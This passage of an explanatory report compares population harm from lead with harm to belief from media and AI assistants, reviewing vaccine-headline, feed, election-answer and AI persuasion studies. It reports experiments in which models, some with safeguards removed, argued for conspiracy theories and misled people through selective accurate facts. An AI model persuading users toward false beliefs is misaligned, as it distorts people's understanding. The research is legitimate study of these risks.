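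Regulators still have to set limits when they can't find a safe dose. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said in 2012 that nobody had identified a safe level of lead for children, and since 2021 it has treated 3.5 µg/dL as elevated. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports that the CDC chose this level because only 2.5% of young American children exceed it, and that a child below it may still have been harmed. Regulators can also use a *benchmark dose*, which *An international pooled analysis for obtaining a benchmark dose* defines as the dose that leads to a specified loss. To set one, they have to say openly how much harm is acceptable. At Bellinger's slope, a loss of one IQ point corresponds to about 2 µg/dL.

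An estimate should also state its baseline openly. *Particulate Air Pollution, Disease, and Death in the Cities and Towns* estimates that 24,604 children born around Pittsburgh in 2019 lost a total of 60,668 IQ points to fine particles in the air, compared with breathing air that contained none. No city has air that clean, so the figure is larger than the loss any clean-air law could prevent.

### Objections to counting this way

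A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. In the town with the common, weak exposure, removing it would spare 30 of the 60,000 exposed people. Each of them has little reason to accept inconvenience for a 1 in 2,000 chance of benefit. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* argues that the high-risk strategy is more attractive for the same reason, since it helps the people who seem most likely to gain.

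When each person gains so little, even a tiny side effect can outweigh the benefit. Rose's example was clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved in a large trial, although fatal complications affected only about 1 in 1,000 people a year. He therefore asked for stronger evidence of safety when a measure adds something new, such as a drug, than when it removes something harmful, such as smoke. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes doctors for accepting his main argument but forgetting this warning. The warning also applies to remedies for small, widespread harms to belief. If an assistant added an alarming caveat to every answer about medicines, and 1 in 1,000 readers stopped taking a drug they needed, the caveat could easily do more harm than the mistakes it prevented.

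Population measures may also widen inequality, especially if they rely on people following advice. If a campaign cut smoking from 20% to 10% among richer people and from 40% to 36% among an equal number of poorer people, overall smoking would fall from 30% to 23%. But poorer people would go from being twice as likely to smoke as richer people to 3.6 times as likely. Taking lead out of petrol avoided this problem because nobody had to change their behaviour, although it did not make exposure equal. Lanphear and two co-authors (2024) report in a review that the air in racially segregated American communities still contains markedly more lead than the air in integrated ones, a difference that a single total would not show.

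The units are also contested. IQ is an average of several abilities, so it can miss damage to one of them, and a sum of IQ points treats a point lost at 130 the same as a point lost at 75. Harm can instead be measured in money. Bellinger cites an estimate that each lost IQ point costs a person $17,815 in lifetime earnings, so a loss of 0.9 points comes to about $16,000 per child. That makes the harm look far from trivial, but it leaves out the value of intelligence to a person beyond earnings.

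Even a count of deaths can depend on the model. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) reports the Global Burden of Disease study's estimate that lead caused about 0.9 million deaths and the loss of 22 million DALYs in 2019. Lanphear's review attributes 5.5 million deaths to lead in the same year from cardiovascular disease alone. Counting can't settle the difference, because most of these deaths can't be distinguished from other deaths from heart disease.

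### What does not carry over to belief

Harm to belief has no agreed unit. Few people would count a false belief about a drug interaction equally with one about the capital of Australia, and misplaced confidence or dependence may involve no error at all. DALYs would cover only part of the harm. In the medicine example, if each of the 2,000 injuries had a weight of 0.2 and lasted six months, they would total 200 DALYs. The other 1,998,000 people with the mistaken belief are not ill, so they would add nothing. If a year of being mistaken had a weight of even 0.0001, they would add about 200 DALYs, doubling the total. We can't check that weight with surveys in which people judge which of two people is healthier, because a false belief is not a state of health.

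Dose is just as hard to measure. A blood test gives one number for lead from all sources. Counting the questions someone asks an assistant is a poor equivalent, because one wrong answer may do more harm than a hundred accurate ones. The effect also depends on how much the person trusts the assistant and what they already believed. Researchers could count only the wrong answers, if they could recognise them, but that would miss the harm to a user whose views narrow through a series of defensible replies.

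Beliefs also pass from person to person, so that people who never use an assistant can still pick up its mistakes. Suppose 60% of a town's people use an assistant that gives a wrong answer, and 12% of them come to believe it. They repeat it to their friends, and 10% of non-users believe it too. Without the assistant, 8% of the whole town would have believed it anyway. A researcher who compared users with non-users would find a relative risk of 1.2 and an attributable fraction of

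0.6 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 10.7%.

In fact 11.2% of the town holds the belief instead of 8%, so the assistant is responsible for

(11.2 − 8) ÷ 11.2 = 28.6%

of the cases. The formula misses more than half of the effect because the comparison group is no longer free of it. Spreading can also work the other way, when a friend who knows better corrects the mistake. Epidemiologists have models for infections, which spread in a similar way, but those models need to know who meets whom and how often the infection passes between them.

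The most important difference is that lead does a child no good, whereas an assistant that misleads some people informs others. Fish is a closer comparison because it contains both methylmercury, which can harm a developing brain, and nutrients that help the brain develop. Bellinger notes that studies which ignore the nutrients tend to underestimate the harm from mercury, because the benefit hides part of it. Similarly, a survey might find that an assistant's users were no worse informed overall than other people, even if the assistant had misled many of them about one subject and taught them a good deal about another.

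Deciding whether to withdraw an AI assistant requires an estimate of its net effect, which takes into account what people would consult instead. If the decision is only whether to correct its answers about drug interactions, the relevant measure is the harm from those answers, since a correction would leave the useful answers in place. Regulators who monitor medicines after approval already have to separate these decisions, because a drug that is worth selling can still need a new warning.

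## What has media research found about flagrant falsehoods and milder distortions?

The nearest thing to a public health estimate for harm to belief is a study that Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They examined Facebook in early 2021, when the United States was starting to vaccinate people against Covid-19. They compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged stories, many of them from respected newspapers, that made the vaccine seem dangerous. They estimated that the unflagged stories did about 46 times as much to discourage Americans from getting vaccinated.

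### Multiplying reach by persuasion

In MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), Allen explains that a story changes behaviour on a large scale only if it is both persuasive and widely seen. The researchers therefore needed to know how many views each story had and how much one view changed a person's intention to get vaccinated.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two online experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to take a Covid-19 vaccine, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and then answered again. Seeing a debunked item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect varied a good deal between items, and a false item did not necessarily discourage vaccination.

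The second experiment tested 90 vaccine articles, all widely shared on Facebook, on 10,122 Americans. Other people rated how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted each headline was, and how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted how much a headline lowered intentions to get vaccinated. False headlines tended to lower intentions more, but falsity made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the suggestion of harm. Whether the headline came from a mainstream site or a low-quality one also made no significant difference.

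This result let them estimate the effect of stories they had not tested. They used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook between January and March 2021. They then weighted each predicted effect by the link's number of views, using data Facebook had released. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the results.

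| | Flagged misinformation | Unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of one view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions per US Facebook user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

Dividing 2.28 by 0.05 gives the 46-fold gap. The figure for flagged posts is easy to check roughly by hand, because Facebook had about 233 million American users and a debunked item lowered intentions by 1.5 points:

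8,700,000 ÷ 233,000,000 × 1.5 ≈ 0.06 percentage points

The average user saw a flagged link 0.04 times, so even a persuasive falsehood could have little effect on average. Unflagged stories had 46 times the total effect despite being less persuasive per view, so they must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million.

A *Chicago Tribune* headline reporting that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never read further. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes an analysis of 35 million public Facebook posts in which users had not clicked on 75% of the news links they shared.

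Facebook's moderation may also explain part of the gap. Facebook deliberately showed flagged posts to fewer people, and the researchers could not separate the effect of this from users' lack of interest. If Facebook had left the worst falsehoods alone, they might have reached many more people, narrowing the gap. Defenders of ranking harms by severity can fairly point out that flagrant harms may make up a small share of the total because somebody is already controlling them.

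### What prevalence metrics leave out

Social media companies often report the *prevalence* of a problem, meaning the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. In early 2021, flagged links received 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links on Facebook, so by this measure Facebook's problem was slight.

If Facebook had removed every flagged link, the prevalence of flagged misinformation would have fallen from 0.3% to zero. But the estimated effect on vaccination intentions would have fallen only from 2.33 points to 2.28, a reduction of about 2%.

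A prevalence metric is a reasonable way to check how well a company enforces its rules, but it is a poor measure of harm. It gives permitted content no weight, however many people see it, and weights every forbidden post equally, however persuasive it is. Facebook had some warning of this at the time. Slashdot's *Facebook Studies the Spread of 'Vaccine Hesitancy'* quotes a *Washington Post* report on an internal Facebook study whose early findings suggested that a large amount of content within the rules might be causing harm in some communities.

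A measure weighted by persuasion would catch this content, but somebody would have to decide what counts as harm. A company that suppressed every story that made people hesitate would also suppress accurate reports of side effects. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), the researchers call the choice between free expression and preventing such harm "an extremely challenging normative question". Allen suggests that platforms prioritize reviewing the accounts with the most followers and let users help moderate content.

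### Accurate stories that mislead

A story can mislead through what it emphasises. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading content, includes a category for "unsupported inference", in which a message encourages a conclusion the evidence does not justify, though its statements may be accurate. The headline about the doctor fits this category. Allen gives another example. In the weeks before the 2020 presidential election, the most popular story on Facebook was about military ballots found in the rubbish, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

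People also use accurate reporting to support misleading claims. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) studied posts on Twitter (now X) between May 2018 and November 2021. They compared articles from reliable outlets that users tended to share alongside misinformation with other articles from the same outlets. Narratives common in misinformation appeared significantly more often in the co-shared articles. Any method that judges a story by its publisher would classify all of these articles as harmless.

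The vaccine researchers, however, measured what people intended to do, not whether they believed anything false. Someone who reads about a real but rare side effect may become both better informed and less willing to be vaccinated. The 2.28-point figure therefore describes an influence on a health decision. Treating all of it as epistemic harm requires assuming that every sceptical story left its readers with a worse picture of the risks.

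### How far to trust the estimate

The 2.3-point fall was also in people's intentions to get vaccinated, which they don't always act on. Among 233 million users, it comes to 5.4 million people, but the researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without this content, presumably because of that gap. Allen calls the 3 million figure a "back-of-the-envelope estimate".

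Most of the total is predicted, since the researchers tested 130 headlines and estimated the effects of over 13,000. Weighting by views also assumes that the tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first, although readers may become used to them. The experiments recorded intentions just after people saw a headline, when the effect was probably strongest. But the data cover only links, not videos, photographs or text posts, so the researchers regard their total as a lower bound.

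Other experiments have found weaker effects. In three experiments reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), a single exposure to true or false information about vaccination did not significantly change people's willingness to get a Covid-19 vaccine. This result doesn't rule out a change of 1.5 points, which is hard to detect without thousands of participants. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from a mixed set of experiments that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small.

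If every headline had half the effect that the researchers estimated, the total effect would halve but the 46-fold gap would stay the same. The gap would shrink only if they had overestimated the effects of unflagged stories by a larger factor than those of flagged ones. They may have done so, because they had to predict the effects of most unflagged stories, but that factor would have to be more than 46 times larger to reverse the order.

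The comparison with a counterfactual baseline is weaker. The estimate covers vaccine-sceptical links and does not subtract the effect of stories that encouraged vaccination, so it is not the net effect of vaccine news on Facebook. Many people would also have heard about the doctor's death from television or a friend.

The study gives a reason for severity-tiered AI policies to count widespread milder harms. Fact-checkers looked for the most blatant falsehoods, much as these policies focus on the most dangerous abilities, and in both cases the items nobody selects can add up to a large total. But the study gives no reason to worry less about catastrophes, because the gap in severity is much larger for AI. The worst Facebook post in the data was only somewhat more persuasive than an ordinary alarming headline, whereas an engineered epidemic is many orders of magnitude worse than a mistaken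 answer about a medicine.

### How rare false news is

Many researchers think the public worries too much about online falsehoods. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, combined data from large panels of Americans to measure what people watched and read between January 2016 and December 2018, on television, computers and phones. The average adult spent 460 minutes a day on media of all kinds, and about 86% of that time had nothing to do with news. People spent over five times as long on television news as on online news. Fake news took up 0.15% of the total:

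460 × 0.0015 = 0.69 minutes, or about 41 seconds a day

This is probably too high, since the researchers' list of 98 fake news sites included heavily partisan ones that also publish true stories. They did not measure how persuasive any of it was, and said that prevalence alone cannot show how influential it was. They suspected that people were at least as likely to be misinformed by ordinary news, or by avoiding news altogether.

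Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider evidence in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and reached a similar view. They complain that journalists quote huge totals without saying what share of all content they represent. For example, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. By contrast, Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

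Exposure is also concentrated. Between July and December 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. Sharing is even more concentrated. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study of 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter in which 0.3% shared 80% of the fake news. Budak and colleagues therefore want platforms to measure and control exposure in the small groups that consume the most, where they think serious harm such as hate crime is most likely.

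This is consistent with the vaccine study, whose researchers also found that flagged falsehoods were rare. Watts is a co-author of all three papers. The vaccine study's estimate is large because it includes ordinary stories, which most studies of false news leave out by classifying whole websites as trustworthy or not.

Even for vaccines, how widespread the problem appears depends on the definition. Budak and colleagues cite a finding that less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. In 2021, when the vaccine was front-page news, a single sceptical headline had tens of millions of views. Methods designed to find a small group of committed sceptics would have done little against it.

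A small share of what people see can also be a large number of posts in total, as Budak and colleagues acknowledge. They think the troll posts probably had little effect because people saw them among so much else. That argument works well for messages that compete for attention but less well for practical advice, because someone who reads one wrong answer about a medicine may act on it even if they read many accurate articles that day.

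### Experiments that changed feeds or paused accounts

Around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta changed what some people saw on its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, to test whether social media was distorting political beliefs on a large scale. In one experiment, they replaced users' ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. After three months, they found no measurable effect on a range of political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that showing people less from like-minded sources, or fewer reshared posts, did not reduce polarisation either.

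Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people to stop using the platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day. The others received $25 to deactivate for one week, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks.

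Deactivation made no significant difference to how much people disliked the other party, how extreme their views on issues were, whether they thought the election legitimate, or whether they voted. People who left Facebook became worse at recognising recent news events, by about 0.10 standard deviations. But they also seemed to get slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.04 standard deviations, and were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. This improvement did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. An overall knowledge score would have hidden these opposite changes, just as the health benefits of eating fish can hide the harm from the mercury in it.

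Allcott and colleagues warn that they could estimate only what happens when individuals leave the platforms for five weeks. If Facebook disappeared, newspapers might cover different stories and friends would have different things to talk about. The people in the experiment had also been using the platforms for a long time, so any lasting influence might already have happened.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found evidence for this last possibility. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* gives the number of users as 4,965. Switching the algorithm on for people used to the chronological feed moved their opinions about current issues to the right, but switching it off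 for people used to the algorithm did not cause a comparable shift to the left. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's views.

The shifts were small, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, and the researchers found no change in which party people supported. Moving to the right is not in itself an error, so the result shows that the algorithm influenced opinions but not whether it left anyone less well informed.

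Other recent experiments have found effects too. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking feeds on 9,386 social media users in 2024 and found a statistically significant reduction in polarisation. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers paid young American adults to follow progressive video creators and answer quizzes about them, and these participants' views on policy moved to the left. Another group followed creators who almost never discussed politics, which helped separate the effect of the content from that of spending more time online.

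### Small effects and large totals

Most of these results are consistent once we consider how small an effect each experiment could have detected. Allcott and colleagues could rule out an effect on voter turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points. That is precise by the standards of social science, but 1.6% of 100 million people is 1.6 million. A company could correctly describe an effect as close to zero for the average user even if that effect changed the behaviour of over a million people.

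In the same experiment, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.16 points among participants. The result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, so it may be due to chance. A real effect of that size could decide many close elections. An experiment with 20,000 people therefore cannot rule out effects that would matter across a country, though this does not show that such effects exist.

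The studies also measured different outcomes. Most American adults have had years to form a view of the two parties, and five weeks without Facebook is unlikely to change it. In early 2021 nobody had long experience of Covid-19 vaccines, and a headline about a death could affect a decision people were about to make. Gauthier and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since opinions on current issues changed while party loyalty did not. Questions people ask an AI assistant about an unfamiliar medicine are more like the vaccine case, although an answer may persuade differently from a headline in a feed.

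### What a staggered roll-out can reveal

As Rose warned, a cause that affects everyone is hard to detect. When a new channel or service reaches some places before others, media researchers can sometimes detect its effects by comparing those places. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used this method in *The Fox News Effect* to study an American cable news channel whose political coverage was to the right of its main competitors'.

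Fox News started in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was available on cable in about 20% of the towns studied. Cable companies had little room for new channels and signed agreements with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns often differed in whether they had Fox News for reasons unrelated to politics. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered the channel in 32.5% of its towns, compared with 7.5% for Adelphia, which signed late.

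DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel. Suppose, to take invented figures, that it rose from 46% to 50% in towns with Fox News and from 46% to 49.5% in the others. The second rise estimates what would have happened anyway, so the effect of the channel is

(50 − 46) − (49.5 − 46) = 0.5 percentage points.

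This comparison works only if both groups of towns would have changed by the same amount without the channel. To test that, DellaVigna and Kaplan repeated the comparison for 1988 to 1992 and 1992 to 1996, before the channel existed, and found no effect. They also adjusted for differences in geography and cable service.

Across 9,256 towns, they found that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The channel was available to about 35% of households in 2000, so they estimated a national effect of 0.15 to 0.2 points, or roughly 200,000 votes. That was far smaller than the overall shift of 3.5 points towards the Republicans in their sample, but they thought it was probably enough to decide an extremely close election. The estimate was sensitive to the data and methods, since an earlier draft had reported no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) later confirmed the approximate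 size of the effect with new data, and found that it grew between 2000 and 2008 as the channel gained viewers and became more conservative.

A roll-out study can detect influence that an experiment on individuals misses. If viewers repeated what they had heard to neighbours who never watched the channel, the neighbours' votes would still count towards the town's total. But if that influence also spread to towns in the comparison group, the estimate would be too low.

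The method relies on vote counts, so it cannot show whether viewers were misled. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out that their reasoning holds whether Fox News was conservative and its rivals neutral, or Fox News was neutral and its rivals liberal. To learn whether viewers were misled, a researcher would have to ask them what they believed and check their answers against the facts.

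## What is known about how AI assistants change beliefs?

Most studies of AI assistants check whether the answers are accurate but don't measure what users came to believe. Fewer experiments measure beliefs before and after a conversation, and a few researchers have examined conversations that people had for their own purposes. No published study appears to have tracked a large group of users to see whether the answers they received led to harm.

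### How often the answers are wrong

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in the early summer of 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading citation, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts, affected 20%. The 20% figure is a better guide to how many answers could leave a reader misinformed, because an answer with no citation can still be true.

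Several groups tested AI assistants' answers about voting before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, tested seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers copied questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording would match what people type, and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The error rates for voting rules come from a sample of answers taken in October.

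de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put questions about ten states to six models in June, in English and Spanish. In the autumn, the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 of the results.

Two more tests produced the highest and lowest figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes one by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news. The other is *AI and Elections*, in which the American pro-democracy group States United studied ChatGPT and Google's AI answers. CyberScoop reported the results of the group's follow-up tests in three states.

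| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | How to vote | A stated fact was wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Same test | How to vote | The answer could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules, in English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Same test | Voting rules, in English | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
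| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Voter guide for an address | Wrong congressional district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| States United, 2026 follow-up | Elections, in three states | Error | 0% |

Testers thus reported rates from zero to 36% within a single year, so nobody can simply look up "the" error rate of AI assistants and put it into a calculation. Much of the spread comes from what the testers asked and what they counted. The follow-up by States United found no errors, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. In the *Post*'s test, 48% of guides did not name a district at all, so the share of all guides that named a wrong one was

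0.52 × 0.22 = 11%.

The share of harmful errors also depends on how they are defined. De la Fuente and colleagues count only the 12% of answers that were inaccurate or outdated as potentially misleading. Yet their coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could cause a voter who followed it to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. By that definition, the share of answers that could do harm is closer to 29%. However, they chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, where models are most likely to be out of date, and they warn readers not to treat the results as a national average.

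Answer quality also varied widely by assistant and language. In their test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary questions in English, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Across all six models, the figure was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. Innovating for the Public Good found that one in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. An average across assistants could therefore hide a group of people who get much worse information than everyone else.

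Accuracy has probably improved. In January 2024, election officials and other experts tested models for AIDP (2024), a project on AI and democracy. A majority of the testers rated half of the answers inaccurate. GPT-4, the best model tested, was inaccurate one time in five. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the questions and judges differed from those of 2026.

The companies' replies to the *Post* mostly described repairs. Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. These replies suggest that ordinary errors are often easy to reduce once someone counts them. The companies could also object that testers don't always use the same products as voters. De la Fuente and colleagues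 tested five of their six models through a developer interface, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

### Chatbots compared with search results

It is hard to judge harm from an error rate without knowing what would have happened without the chatbot, and few tests include that comparison. An exception is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run in July with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The testers wrote two questions about each of 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China or Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot corrected the premise.

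Across all 30 questions, six chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. NPR then compared how often chatbots and ordinary search engines failed completely. It counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. People who switched from search to a chatbot for such questions would, if anything, have seen less propaganda.

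The short AI summaries above search results did worse, debunking falsehoods less often than the links beneath them. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, but Microsoft Bing's did not. Search summaries also reach more people than chatbots do. De la Fuente and colleagues cite surveys in which about 10% of Americans say they get news from chatbots, while 60% say they read AI-generated search summaries.

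Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first point is fair, because a test built from propaganda can't show how often people meet false answers in ordinary use. The second depends on how much of an answer people read. When asked about an invented report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI repeated the claim and didn't express doubts until the sixth paragraph, and nobody measured how many readers would have got that far.

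Other testers disagree about how well assistants handle current falsehoods. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims from the internet even after the charity had published corrections. But in de la Fuente and colleagues' test, no model endorsed false or misleading claims about elections more than 4% of the time in English. The models they tested were better at rejecting well-known falsehoods than at explaining how to vote. This pattern would make sense if developers concentrate on flagrant errors, but it could also arise because fact-checkers write far more about claims of stolen elections than about voter identification rules in Utah.

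### What people take from an answer

People can misunderstand a good answer from an AI model, or fail to get one because they left out a necessary detail. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever source they would normally consult at home.

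When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. Users often described the scenario incompletely and did not always pick the right suggestion from the reply. Someone judging by the models' accuracy alone would have expected about one wrong conclusion in 20, but about two in three people failed to name a relevant condition. The assistants did not cause most of those failures, because people without them did no better.

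Other experiments have found that assistants leave people better informed. In trials with 2,858 people in Britain, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, found that researching political issues with a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as searching the web did. If this holds for everyday use, moving from search to chatbots would leave political knowledge roughly unchanged.

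Tools built to inform voters can do better. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested BallotBot, a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures, against the traditional printed-style voter guide. On questions whose answers were deep in the guide, BallotBot users were 18% more accurate and 10% faster. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial with 2,474 voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Voters with an AI guide reported a closer match between their policy preferences and the candidates they chose, and less hostility towards the other party, than those who used their preferred source of election information.

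The Stanford guide drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, but a general assistant may draw on any source, reliable or not. Schaul and Duncan found that one wrong congressional district given by ChatGPT came from a largely AI-generated website, whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". The trials show how much good an assistant can do with reliable sources, but those benefits can't be counted against the errors of products that lack such sources.

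### Experiments in deliberate persuasion

Persuasion experiments measure how far a conversation can move a belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Nearly all the theories they named were false. Each participant then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory.

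The table gives the average change in belief, in points on that scale. The first three rows come from separate experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest from a fourth experiment with newer models.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
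| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for true claims than for false ones. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no significant difference. Participants rated the misleading GPT-4o as more collaborative than the debunking one and its arguments as better, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an answer was sound.

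Other results are more encouraging. The instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and barely reduced the beneficial effect. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 to promote the theory, but the model mostly argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Debunking also produced more of the very large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

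Correction also worked. After the first experiment, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending up lower than before the experiment. But this correction was close to ideal, because it came immediately, addressed exactly what each person had heard, and acknowledged that they had been misled. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a medicine will usually get no such correction. Because the researchers rightly corrected everyone, they could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

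In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a debunking conversation with a model lowered belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by about 20% among 2,190 participants, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also found that GPT-4o could mislead people even when it had to be truthful, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by about five points. A company that checked only whether each sentence was true would miss this effect, just as fact-checkers on Facebook missed alarming but accurate vaccine headlines.

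False beliefs may spread less readily than they form. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by less than nine points for Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The proportion fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions. People seem to be more careful about what they tell others than about what they believe, although the researchers measured only whether they intended to share their posts.

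Conversations with AI also change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. When the researchers questioned some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

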